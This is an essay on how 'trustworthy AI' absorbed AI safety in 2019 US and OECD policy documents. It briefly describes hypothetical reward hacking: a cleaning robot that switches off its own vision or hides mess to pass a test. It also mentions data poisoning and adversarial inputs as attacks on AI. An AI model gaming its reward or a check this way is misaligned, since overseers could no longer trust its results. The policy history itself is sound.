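# How "trustworthy AI" became the policy term that included AI safety, 2019

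## AI safety and trustworthy computing before 2019

Trustworthy AI is a policy term for artificial intelligence with a listed set of qualities, such as safety, security and transparency, that are said to justify relying on it. The term spread through government documents in 2019. In February, a United States executive order on AI used the language of trustworthiness. In May, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI. In August, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, also used the language of trustworthiness in a plan for AI standards. The OECD principles and the NIST plan both include safety as one of several attributes.

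People disagree about whether making AI safety part of "trustworthy AI" did safety any good. Some argue that safety lost priority, meaning or resources by becoming one item on a list. Others think the change let officials turn safety into tasks, tests and records that an auditor can check. The dispute is partly about words that were already in use. "AI safety" came from machine learning researchers worried about systems that pursue the wrong goal, while "trustworthiness" came from computer engineers worried about telephone networks, the internet and later cars and power grids.

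### Accidents and the cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which became a standard overview of the field. The paper treated AI safety as the reduction of accident risk. It defined an accident as a case in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the deployed system produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. This definition excludes deliberate misuse. The paper also set aside privacy, security, fairness and economic effects. The researchers supported work on all of these but regarded accidents as a separate class of problem. The lists of 2019 put several of these topics back next to safety.

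Much of the public discussion of AI accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as those involving superintelligence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that accidents could be discussed productively, and more precisely, without them. It focused on problems that researchers could already study through experiments, but expected these problems to matter more as systems gained autonomy.

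"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, grouped by where in the design process the mistake enters. Two come from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning fast may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking. A third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often. The robot should throw away a candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor. The last two problems concern learning. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the robot try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift is the problem that habits a robot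 learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Even the vase problem is hard, and anyone who wants a safety test will meet the same difficulty. The designer can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything else it might break. A more general idea is to penalise change by subtracting from the reward some distance d(s_i, s_0) between the office's current state, s_i, and its starting state, s_0. This robot will leave the vase alone, but it will also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better baseline is the state that would have come about if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a machine halfway through carrying a heavy box. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

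Amodei and colleagues also considered empowerment, a measure from information theory of roughly how much an agent's actions can determine its future state. This measure can understate an agent's impact. For example, if a robot can press or not press a button that cuts power to a million houses, that choice counts as a single bit. The researchers proposed such measures as a direction for research, and an inspector could not have used any of them.

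Later work continued to use this set of problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), researchers matched three of them to real use cases and looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks did not deal with adequately. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the robot example again, this time with the robot doing housework, and says that methods from general software safety engineering apply to AI only in part. It also draws on a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that widens the field to include systemic safety, the safety of the larger setting in which people use a system. By then AI safety covered much more than accidents inside one machine, but in 2019 the accident definition was still the natural one to use.

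### Trustworthiness as an engineering term

By the early 1990s, computer scientists were grouping safety with security and reliability under the word "trustworthiness". AI played little part in this earlier history of the term. The National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999) gave the fullest statement of the idea. It covered networked information systems, with the telephone network and the internet as the main cases. Two US defence bodies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Security Agency, had requested the study, and Fred Schneider of Cornell University chaired the committee.

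The committee wrote that a trustworthy system does what people expect it to do, and nothing else, despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attack. It listed correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability as attributes of trustworthiness. Safety was on this list twenty years before the OECD adopted its principles. The committee's glossary defines safety as the assurance that a system will not cause physical harm to people or property.

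The 1999 meaning of safety only partly overlaps with the 2016 meaning of accident. A robot that breaks a vase has failed under both. A robot that throws a blanket over a spill and reports a clean room has failed in a way that worried Amodei and colleagues, but it has caused no physical harm, and an engineer in 1999 would probably have called this a failure of correctness. Conversely, an attacker who takes over a control system and injures someone has caused a safety failure in the 1999 sense but not an accident in the 2016 sense.

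The committee wanted an umbrella term because separate professions had grown up around reliability, security and the other attributes, and each existing word came with its own "intellectual baggage of priorities". The new word was meant to imply no such priorities. Critics of the 2019 documents would later complain of a similar neutrality, but the committee chose it deliberately, on the engineering grounds that the attributes interfere with one another. Denying everyone access to a database protects its confidentiality but destroys its availability. Keeping extra copies of a component makes a system more reliable but gives attackers more places to break in. Improving one attribute without watching the others can easily leave the whole system worse off.

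The National Research Council also observed that the market had responded best on attributes buyers could easily evaluate, such as reliability, and less well on security, where the exposure is hard to quantify. Listing safety with other attributes therefore does not mean it will get equal effort. The council's committee also thought little of the available methods of assurance, which are meant to establish that a system deserves trust. Testing can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain. The committee called it unrealistic to assume, as all the methods did, that designers know what "correct" means for their system before and during development. Seventeen years later, the designers of the imaginary robot did not know this about their own system.

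The term then attracted research funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, first invited proposals under *Trusted Computing (TC)* (2001), followed by Cyber Trust in 2004, Trustworthy Computing in 2007 and a programme on secure and trustworthy systems in 2011. The *Cyber Trust Program Solicitation* invited work towards computing systems on which people can "justifiably rely", where "justifiably" is the important word. But NSF told Cyber Trust applicants to understand the term as security, privacy, dependability, reliability and usability, a list that no longer included safety.

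Microsoft also left safety out of trustworthy computing. Bill Gates sent his staff a memo on the subject in January 2002, and the company's white paper listed security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. Safety was therefore not always treated as part of trustworthiness. A plausible explanation is that office software and web servers rarely injure anyone, and that people add safety to the list when computers start to move physical objects.

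Before 2019, NIST treated safety as one part of trustworthiness in its work on cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and act on physical things, as in a self-driving car, a pacemaker or an electricity grid. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in 2017 after a first release in May 2016, cites the link to the physical world as the reason for heightened concern about trustworthiness, then lists the concerns as security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. Its worked examples include autonomous vehicles. Trustworthiness is one of nine "aspects" in the framework, along with timing, data, business concerns and others, according to Griffor, Greer and colleagues, who edited a companion volume.

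In August 2016, two months after the cleaning robot example first appeared, NIST held a two-day workshop called *Exploring the Dimensions of Trustworthiness*. The organisers repeated the 1999 argument that specialists usually study safety, security and the other concerns in isolation, and that work on one can damage another. They asked each group of specialists which metrics it already had and what data it would need for better ones. They also planned to examine one risk scenario for all the concerns together, choosing from a pacemaker case, a power plant failure and a hacked vehicle. Industry used much the same list of concerns. *A Short Introduction into Trustworthiness* (2018), from a consortium for internet-connected industrial equipment, lists safety, security, reliability, resilience and privacy, and cites the 1999 committee for a similar list.

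NIST's definition of trustworthiness, which Packt's *Trustworthiness of an IIoT system* reproduces, begins with "the demonstrable likelihood that the system performs according to designed behavior". This is sensible for a bridge sensor but harder to apply to the cleaning robot that blinds itself. Its designers wanted a clean office, but they rewarded it for seeing no mess. The robot fails, as it should, if "designed behavior" means what the designers intended, but it passes if the phrase means what they specified. Engineers who write specifications for brakes seldom have to choose between these readings, but much of AI safety research is about the difference between intended and specified behavior.

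Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had been one of the reviewers of the 1999 study, later joined this tradition to AI explicitly. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, wrote that after two decades of research "trustworthy" had come to mean six overlapping properties:

- reliability: the system does the right thing
- safety: it does no harm
- security: it can withstand attack
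- privacy: it protects a person's identity and data
- availability: it is running when someone needs it
- usability: a human can use it easily

For AI, Wing added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical use of data and results to an older group of properties that included safety, and she left room for more. She wrote in February 2020, after the policy documents had appeared, so her list alone cannot prove what "trustworthy" meant earlier. But the 1999 committee and the NIST framework had both included safety well before anyone drafted the OECD principles. AI mostly added fairness, transparency and related properties. At least for the engineering term, safety was on the list before 2019, so it is wrong to say that it was pushed into somebody else's list that year. This does not show whether safety kept any weight there. Wing reports that in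 October 2019 NSF announced a programme to fund national AI institutes, with trustworthy AI as one of its six themes, and that this theme emphasised properties such as reliability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

Wing's own proposal for building trust was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a property. The traditional task is to show that a program M satisfies a property P, such as "this program never gets stuck", for every input or every possible run. This is written M ⊨ P. Machine-learned models make the task harder because they deal in probabilities and their behaviour depends on data, including data that nobody has seen yet. Wing therefore writes the task as D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data on which the claim should hold. The proof doesn't need to cover all possible data, since a model only has to work on the kind that the world produces,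 but somebody has to specify that kind. She leaves open how to trust that description, though she suggests statistical checks and gradual refinement.

Wing also concedes that verification works only for properties people can formalise, and that some desirable ones, including transparency and ethics, may never be formalised. The vase example suggests that at least part of safety belongs in that group. A proof that a robot satisfies a property is only as useful as the property itself, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) could not formally state the right property for side effects.

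### Trust and trustworthiness

In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) describe trust as people's response to a technology or to the process behind it, and call a technology trustworthy if it has properties that justify trust. Either can exist without the other. People can distrust a sound system because of a newspaper story, or rely on a bad one for years. Whether people use an AI service is a poor guide to both, since they may use one they do not fully trust if they see no alternative.

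Toreini and colleagues take their model of trust from research on organisations. In this model, one party judges another by its ability in a specific domain, its benevolence (how far it seems to want the first party's good), and its integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles). Later researchers added predictability. The model was made for colleagues and companies, and benevolence does not apply well to a machine, so it makes more sense to ask about the benevolence of the firm that sells it. In the model, trust is also conditional, because one party trusts another to do a particular thing under particular conditions. A government that says it wants "public trust in AI" has not specified what AI should be trusted to do or under what conditions.

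The distinction matters in practice because a government can try to increase public trust in a technology without changing the technology. In Britain, a House of Lords committee declared a crisis of trust in science in 2000, and much effort then went into explaining science better, on the theory that people were sceptical because they lacked knowledge. According to Toreini and colleagues, researchers now widely reject that approach because members of the public weigh scientific claims for themselves.

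The engineering tradition never fully separated a system's trustworthiness from people's belief in it. The National Research Council deliberately gave its study a title in which "trust" can be read as a noun or a verb. In its view, a trustworthy system must behave as expected and must also reinforce people's belief that it will continue to do so. Meeting the second requirement depends on people as well as the system, and the committee knew that the popular press and advocacy groups can shape such beliefs.

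By 2018 governments, companies and campaign groups were publishing many sets of principles for AI. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the relevant techniques, compares 32 such documents from 2016 to 2019 against four technical properties: fairness, explainability, auditability and safety. All but four of the documents mention safety, but the category includes protection against malicious attackers as well as accidental failure. Toreini and colleagues say that their own review of the category gives more attention to security and privacy than to safety itself.

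Only one of the 32 titles contains the word "trustworthy". It is the title of the draft ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in December 2018. The group published its final guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles. The phrase therefore appeared first in a European policy document, although American engineers had used the adjective for a generation.

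### How a voluntary standard comes to bind anyone

Principles of this kind are not binding. In the United States, they are usually put into practice through technical standards, which are documents that set rules or characteristics for repeated use. Most of these standards come from private bodies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, sets out how agencies should deal with standards. Its revised Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016) counts definitions, test methods, performance requirements and management practices as standards, but excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional rules of personal conduct. The exclusion matters for AI because many of the early documents were codes of ethics.

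A committee at a standards body writes a voluntary consensus standard, and its members may include companies, researchers, public interest groups and government staff. The process must be open to interested parties and balanced so that no single interest dominates. It must give members notice of meetings, time to study drafts and a fair way to settle objections, and it must include an appeals procedure. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. OMB admits that fees and working methods can make it hard for small firms, public interest groups and the general public to take part, and asks agencies to consider this when they choose a standard.

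The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use a suitable voluntary standard, where one exists, instead of their own. The exceptions are cases where using it would be unlawful or "impractical", a broad term that covers standards that are inadequate, ineffective or more burdensome than an alternative. An agency that writes its own standard instead of using a voluntary one must send OMB its reasons through NIST.

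An agency that wants to buy cleaning robots, for example, looks for a voluntary consensus standard on robot safety. If it finds a good one, it cites the standard in the contract, which makes it binding on the supplier who signs. A regulator can do the same for a whole industry by citing the standard in a regulation. If no suitable standard exists, the agency can use one from outside the consensus process, ask a standards body to start work on one, or write its own. It should prefer a performance standard, which specifies the result (such as a maximum number of collisions on a test course), to a prescriptive one, which specifies the means (such as a rubber bumper of a certain thickness). Somebody then has to check that the robot complies. This check, called conformity assessment, can range from the supplier's own declaration to testing and certification by an outside body. OMB does not favour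 one form over another.

Performance standards suit a field in which designs change every few months, but a system can pass the test without doing what the standard intends. If the test counts visible mess, a cleaning robot can pass by hiding the mess. Slow review is also a difficulty. OMB asks agencies to review the standards cited in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner for urgent matters of health and safety or to keep up with technology.

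The circular leaves agencies to determine the acceptable level of risk and the level of protection, and to balance risk against cost. A committee of engineers can agree on how to count collisions, but a regulator with authority over the product, if there is one, decides how many are too many.

Trade law also gives these committees influence abroad. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A country that helps write an early international standard for AI may therefore determine part of other countries' regulations.

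## The American AI Initiative order of February 2019

On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, an instruction to federal agencies that launched the American AI Initiative. The text appeared three days later in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy drafted much of it, according to Cornillie, in *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*. The order's main concern is that the United States should keep its lead in AI, for the sake of its economy and its national security. It sets out five principles:

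- The United States must drive technological breakthroughs in AI.
- It must drive the development of technical standards, and reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI.
- It must train workers to develop and use AI.
- It must foster public trust and confidence in AI, and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values.
- It must promote an international environment that supports American research and opens markets for American AI industries, while keeping critical technology away from rivals.

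The order gives agencies six objectives based on these principles. Five are to invest in research, give researchers better access to federal data and computing resources, reduce barriers to the use of AI, train researchers and users, and carry out a plan for protecting the American advantage in AI. The other concerns technical standards.

Section 6(d) gave NIST 180 days, until 10 August, to issue a plan for how the government should take part in developing standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" that use AI. The plan had to cover the government's priority needs for standards, the standards bodies that agencies should join to support American leadership, and the opportunities for and challenges to that leadership. It also had to follow OMB's Circular A-119, which sets a preference for voluntary standards from private bodies.

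The order does not define "trustworthy" for NIST. It defines only two terms, "open data" and "artificial intelligence", and the second is defined as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by a list of things the government might fund. That definition may be useful for budgeting, but it doesn't help engineers test a system.

### "Safe" and "trust" in the text

The order is short enough to count the relevant words.

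| Word | Times used | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 | testing and deployment of AI, for which agencies should reduce barriers |
| safety | 3 | federal data, models and computing resources |
| trust | 4 | the public's attitude to AI |
| trustworthy | 1 | AI systems that standards should support |
| civil liberties (or civil liberty) | 7 | protections to keep while promoting AI |
| fairness, transparency, accountability, risk | 0 | |

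The order's second principle calls for fewer barriers to "safe" testing, to help create new industries and get existing ones to adopt AI. Because the principle specifies safe testing, an agency could argue for keeping a rule against unsafe testing. But the order doesn't assign anyone to decide which tests are safe.

All three uses of "safety" are about sharing government resources. Agencies must protect safety, security, privacy and confidentiality when they open their data and models to outside researchers. They must also identify safety and security concerns that might hinder this access, including concerns about combining data and models. An agency might worry, for example, that detailed records of a power grid would help a saboteur. That is a safety concern about what people could do with a dataset. None of the three passages covers accidents caused by an AI system, such as a cleaning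 robot knocking over a vase.

In the order, "trust" always means the public's trust. The fourth principle calls for it "in order to fully realize the potential of AI technologies", so trust is valuable mainly because it leads to adoption. The order required OMB to write a regulatory memorandum and, to earn this trust, to let the public comment on a draft. Consultation may well increase trust, but it doesn't change any AI system. When NIST (2019) responded to the order on 14 February, its director, Walter Copan, similarly said that a key to adoption was that AI technologies "be seen as trustworthy". Toreini and colleagues would distinguish this from actually being trustworthy, which is really the only one of the two that a standards agency can test.

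The order can be read more generously, because "trustworthy" had included safety in much of the engineering literature since 1999 and in NIST's own framework for cyber-physical systems since 2016. Someone who gave NIST the word could reasonably have expected it to cover safety. But the order does not require this, and NIST could have met every condition in section 6(d) without mentioning safety.

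The order never mentions fairness or transparency, so the long lists of attributes that people now associate with trustworthy AI came from later documents. After a White House summit on AI in May 2018, a group from industry and universities had already objected that the summit made no mention of accountability, transparency, ethics and fairness, according to MeriTalk's *Ethics a Crucial Link in DoD's AI Strategy*.

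The White House used looser language when it publicised the order. A fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), described NIST's task as leading the development of "technical and safety standards", a phrase that does not appear in the order. A press release, *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), promised guidance for the "safe and trustworthy creation and adoption" of AI and added "secure, portable, and interoperable" to the three adjectives in section 6(d). Officials apparently felt free to add qualities to the list from the first day, and treated safety as an obvious one.

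### What the standards were for

The only technical aim in the objective on standards is to minimise "vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors". Standards should also reflect federal priorities for innovation, public trust and public confidence, and the government should develop international standards to promote and protect those priorities. The principles add commercial aims: new industries and wider adoption at home, and open markets abroad. International standards can help open foreign markets because, under the trade rules described earlier, countries must generally base their technical regulations on them. A company whose home standard becomes the international one has less to change before it can export.

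The objective covers resistance to attack, which Amodei and colleagues treated as a security problem separate from accidents. It has no equivalent for accidents. The word "robust" in section 6(d) might cover them, since robustness to unfamiliar conditions was one of the five problems listed in 2016. But engineers also use "robust" to mean resistant to attack, and the order doesn't make clear which meaning applies.

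The order also does not call for a test of whether a system pursues the goal its designers intended, a limit on acceptable harm, or any check that products comply. It does not oblige companies to follow the standards once they exist.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI* (2019) that the order was mostly rhetoric. Congress creates the agencies and controls the budget, so a president generally cannot force them to adopt particular policies, and Calo took the order's frequent "as appropriate" and "consistent with applicable law" as signs of this. He thought only Congress could fund AI research on a significant scale or require safety standards. His point weakens the order as evidence for dilution. If the president could not have imposed safety requirements on industry by executive order, their absence is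 weak evidence of how much he or his staff cared about safety. But this does not explain why the drafters left safety out of NIST's instructions, since including it would have taken only one word.

### Reactions at the time

Most of the early criticism was about money. O'Brien (2019) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence* that the plan had no funding details. This troubled Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought other countries, especially China, were investing more aggressively. Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the plan took some steps in the right direction but had too little detail. She wanted the administration to take ethical problems seriously. Bradford Newman, a lawyer who was campaigning for an AI regulator, said the plan did too little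 for workers who might lose their jobs.

Cornillie collected similar views for Bloomberg Government. Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, complained that the order didn't mention "a single cent in new funding". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected it to have little effect without more money. An executive at Dell's federal contracting business welcomed the order because he thought a presidential mandate would help officials who did not feel empowered to buy new technology. Cornillie counted 11 directives with deadlines of 90 to 180 days, and noted that some restated work already under way. Lashinsky (2019) was harsher in a *Fortune* article titled *President Trump's A.I. Plan Is Management Consultant Fluff*.

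The American Action Forum, a think tank, called the order a good first step in *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). It pointed out that the review of agency rules could lead to deregulation, and that executive orders do not apply to independent agencies. The order would therefore not cover the Federal Trade Commission, which the think tank considered the most important regulator of AI.

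None of the people O'Brien and Cornillie quoted complained that the order neglected accidents or technical safety. This suggests that the complaint about dilution was not an obvious one in February 2019, though the evidence is weak because reporters on a deadline choose whom to call.

### Safety in the research plans of 2016 and 2019

Safety was much more prominent in the government's separate plan for AI research. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates federal science policy, had issued the first version, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, in 2016 under President Obama. The fourth of its seven strategies was to "ensure the safety and security of AI systems".

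The council listed four sources of difficulty under that heading. Designers cannot test every state of a complex environment. A system that keeps learning after deployment may behave unpredictably. The goals programmers write down may differ from the ones they intended. People who use a system may affect its safety by responding to it in different ways. The third difficulty, which the council called goal misspecification, is the problem of the robot that blinds itself. The council cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) among its sources.

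The strategy ended with a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". AI systems might eventually rewrite much of their own software, the council wrote, and it called for four lines of research to keep such systems safe:

- architectures in which a system is monitored for consistency with its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system during evaluation
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
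- value frameworks that provably survive self-modification

In June 2019, the council published an update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). It kept a separate strategy for safety and security, with the same number and title, and repeated the long-term passage, the four difficulties and the citation word for word. The term "trustworthy AI" had therefore absorbed safety only partly, even within one government.

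The passage may have survived because officials still believed in it, or because nobody had a reason to delete it. The council produced the update by writing a new opening for each of the seven strategies and keeping most of the 2016 text below it. It had asked the public for comments in September 2018 and received nearly 50 responses, none of which called for removing a strategy.

The new opening to the fourth strategy is better evidence of what officials were thinking in 2019. It is titled "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems", and much of it is about attacks. An attacker can use a doctored input to make a system do the wrong thing, poison its training data so that it learns the wrong thing, or make it reveal private information from that data. Three of the new research programmes the council listed were also about attacks, two from the intelligence agencies' research arm and one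 from the Pentagon's. But the council's idea of safety went beyond security. It asked for ways to evaluate and contain AI that would "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI", and for new measures of the safety of increasingly powerful systems. It also wanted proof that a system does what it is supposed to do "and no more", which is close to the definition of trustworthiness from 1999.

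Both versions of this strategy place trust, explainability and verification under the heading of safety and security. In the sixth strategy, on standards and benchmarks, the 2019 text instead lists safety as one of eight qualities of trustworthy AI, which must also be secure, reliable, resilient, explainable and transparent, preserve privacy, and avoid inappropriate bias. But the 2016 plan had already listed safety as one of ten areas that needed standards, along with areas such as usability and interoperability. People who plan standards therefore seem to have treated safety as one item in a list before "trustworthy AI" became the fashionable term.

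The summary of the fourth strategy also changed. In 2016 it began with the condition that, before AI systems are in widespread use, "assurance is needed" that they will operate safely and securely. The 2019 summary replaced this with the aim of learning how to design systems that are "reliable, dependable, safe, and trustworthy". The condition remains only in the body of the plan.

Neither version had much force outside research. The 2019 update deliberately excludes policy and regulation, and it sets no research agenda for any particular agency. Long-term safety had also been a minor concern for policy in 2016, so the 2019 term had little of it to push out. A companion report in 2016 concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,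 a non-profit that works on the problem, reproduces the passage. The report argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near term whether or not the worries were justified, starting with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible.

The Pentagon also kept the older term, "AI safety". The Department of Defense released a summary of its AI strategy on 12 February 2019, the day after Trump signed the order, and listed "leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of five lines of effort. Cornillie saw this emphasis as an attempt to reassure technology companies, some of whose employees had protested against military work. The text under that heading covers less than the heading suggests. It commits the department to systems that are "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure", to explainable AI and to better testing. Most of these commitments could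 have appeared unchanged under "trustworthy AI".

By February 2020 the White House had moved further towards the new term. The progress report from its Office of Science and Technology Policy, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), has a chapter on "trustworthy AI" in government services, a subject that none of the order's six objectives directly addressed. The report also lists the lack of reasonable guarantees of safety, security, robustness and resiliency as one of the "technical hurdles to trust". It thus treats safety as a means of gaining trust, whereas the research plan had made building trust a topic under safety.

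The office reported $973.5 million of unclassified, non-defence federal investment in AI research for the 2020 fiscal year, the first time the government had published such a figure agency by agency. The total does not show how much went to safety. The report no longer seems to draw a firm line between "safe" and "trustworthy". The executive summary calls for fewer obstacles to AI's "safe development, testing, deployment, and adoption", and the opening letter uses "trustworthy" before the same four nouns.

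## The OECD AI Principles of May 2019

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form a group of experts to work out principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". The OECD was already writing its principles when President Trump signed the February order, and the White House office that drafted much of the order had a representative in the expert group.

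More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups joined the expert group. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. The committee drew on their work to write a draft, consulted other parts of the OECD, and approved a final version at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The OECD's Council adopted it at a meeting of ministers on 22 May. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two members in the group, explains that the OECD reviewed the group's proposals and developed them into the final principles.

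The OECD's list of participants includes Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind. OpenAI researchers had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), so someone in the group had almost certainly heard of machines that pursue the wrong goal. But the group also had members from IBM, Microsoft, trade unions, privacy organisations and the Russian government, and most of them had other concerns.

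In November 2019, the OECD (2019) published a paper on the group's deliberations, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. Its abstract presents two main products, a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of a system's life. It mentions "anxieties and ethical concerns" about AI, but not safety. The abstract is weak evidence of what 50 people discussed over five months. The OECD's book from the same year, whose policy chapter builds on the group's work, is a better guide to what the OECD meant by safety.

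### What the United States wanted

The group included three American officials: Adam Murray of the State Department, Fiona Alexander of the Commerce Department, and Jim Kurose of both the National Science Foundation and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kurose helped run the subgroup on the life cycle of an AI system, from design to operation. All three clauses of Principle 1.4, on safety, rely on the idea of a life cycle, so an American official probably had some influence on the principle.

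The public statements are mostly about innovation. Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, gave a speech in Paris the day before the adoption (LittleSis, a public database on powerful people, has a copy). He said that the United States had helped to draft the principles, and praised them for calling for "flexible, light touch policy environments". The Recommendation contains neither "flexible" nor "light touch". In the nearest passage, the OECD asks governments to review and adapt their rules, as appropriate, "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI", which could in principle include adding rules.

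Kratsios also warned against "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition". He wanted policy to rest on evidence, and thought the only way to gather it was to allow innovation first. This is a reasonable way to learn about minor accidents, but it works less well for accidents that are too large to learn from. A month later, the National Science and Technology Council reissued a research plan in which it called for work on this kind of speculative harm.

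Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, described the OECD as a place where the United States could "promote a pro-innovation agenda". She kept safety when she shortened the title of the fourth principle to "safety and security". Andrew Wyckoff, a director at the OECD, told the National Observer (2019) that the Americans were keen on a path in line with the OECD's values, and officials said that the United States was among the countries that wanted the text to reinforce democratic values and human rights. The obvious contrast was with China, which does not belong to the OECD. MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* pointed to China's use of face recognition and its surveillance of ethnic groups.

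These people all spoke after the negotiations had ended, when governments tend to praise whatever they have agreed to. Their statements are therefore decent evidence that the administration wanted little new regulation, but hardly any evidence of what it wanted the text to include about safety.

### The five principles

The Recommendation addresses most of its principles to "AI actors", its term for the organisations and people who play an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. The principles are:

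- **1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** People should pursue good outcomes from AI for humanity and the planet, such as less inequality and a protected environment.
- **1.2 Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and non-discrimination, and should build in safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination".
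- **1.3 Transparency and explainability.** AI actors should let people know when they are dealing with AI, and give anyone it harms enough plain information to challenge the result.
- **1.4 Robustness, security and safety.** AI systems should work properly and should not be unreasonably dangerous, and AI actors should keep records and manage risks.
- **1.5 Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

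Five recommendations to governments follow, on research, digital infrastructure, regulation, workers and international cooperation.

The Recommendation defines five terms, but "trustworthy" is not one of them. Readers have to infer that trustworthy AI is the kind that results when people follow the principles. As a list of attributes, the principles are slightly odd, because four of the five are wholly about what people should do. Only 1.4 contains a sentence about what AI systems should be, which is "robust, secure and safe". Many of the other duties apply only as far as they are appropriate to the context and "consistent with the state of art", but the OECD did not attach that qualification to this sentence. Safety is one of the very few requirements that the principles place on AI systems themselves, which counts against the view that the OECD buried it in a list.

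The rest of the document gives safety less attention. "Safe" and "safety" occur six times in the Recommendation, four of them in principle 1.4. The other two concern data sharing and worker safety. The preamble lists the economy, competition, jobs, equality, democracy and human rights, privacy and digital security as things AI might disrupt, but does not mention physical harm or accidents. The recommendations to governments do not call for testing AI systems for safety. They also do not specifically mention funding safety research, although "trustworthy AI" research could include it.

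### Principle 1.4, clause by clause

Clause (a) sets the standard that an AI system should "function appropriately" and not pose "unreasonable safety risk" throughout its life. This applies in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions.

"Unreasonable" is a term from consumer protection. A kettle can scald people and still be a reasonable product, but a kettle whose handle melts is not. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, which explains the principle to policymakers, says existing laws already identify unreasonable safety risks in areas such as consumer protection. It leaves governments to determine how far those laws apply to AI. The policy chapter of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) defines safe AI systems almost circularly, as systems that do not pose unreasonable safety risks. The OECD therefore borrowed a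 threshold from product law instead of setting its own. Courts and regulators have had decades to work out what that threshold means for products like kettles, but very little time to do so for software that learns.

The part about misuse makes the clause broader than the research definition of an accident, which excluded deliberate misuse. For example, if a child can be expected to ride on a cleaning robot, the manufacturer has to plan for that. The clause also addresses a gap by covering the whole life of the system. As the OECD explained in the book, safety rules tend to regulate "finished" hardware, whereas some AI products keep changing after they are sold.

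Most of the book's discussion of safety is about products that hurt people. It covers who should be liable, whether they should be liable without fault, what counts as a "defect" in an AI product, and who has to prove it. European law had made producers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, but the OECD thought that AI made "product", "defect" and "damage" harder to define. The book's main example is the self-driving car. To be sure that a car will not hit a child who runs into the street, engineers need far more examples of this than they can collect on real roads, so they simulate them. Google was simulating more than 4.8 million kilometres of driving a day.

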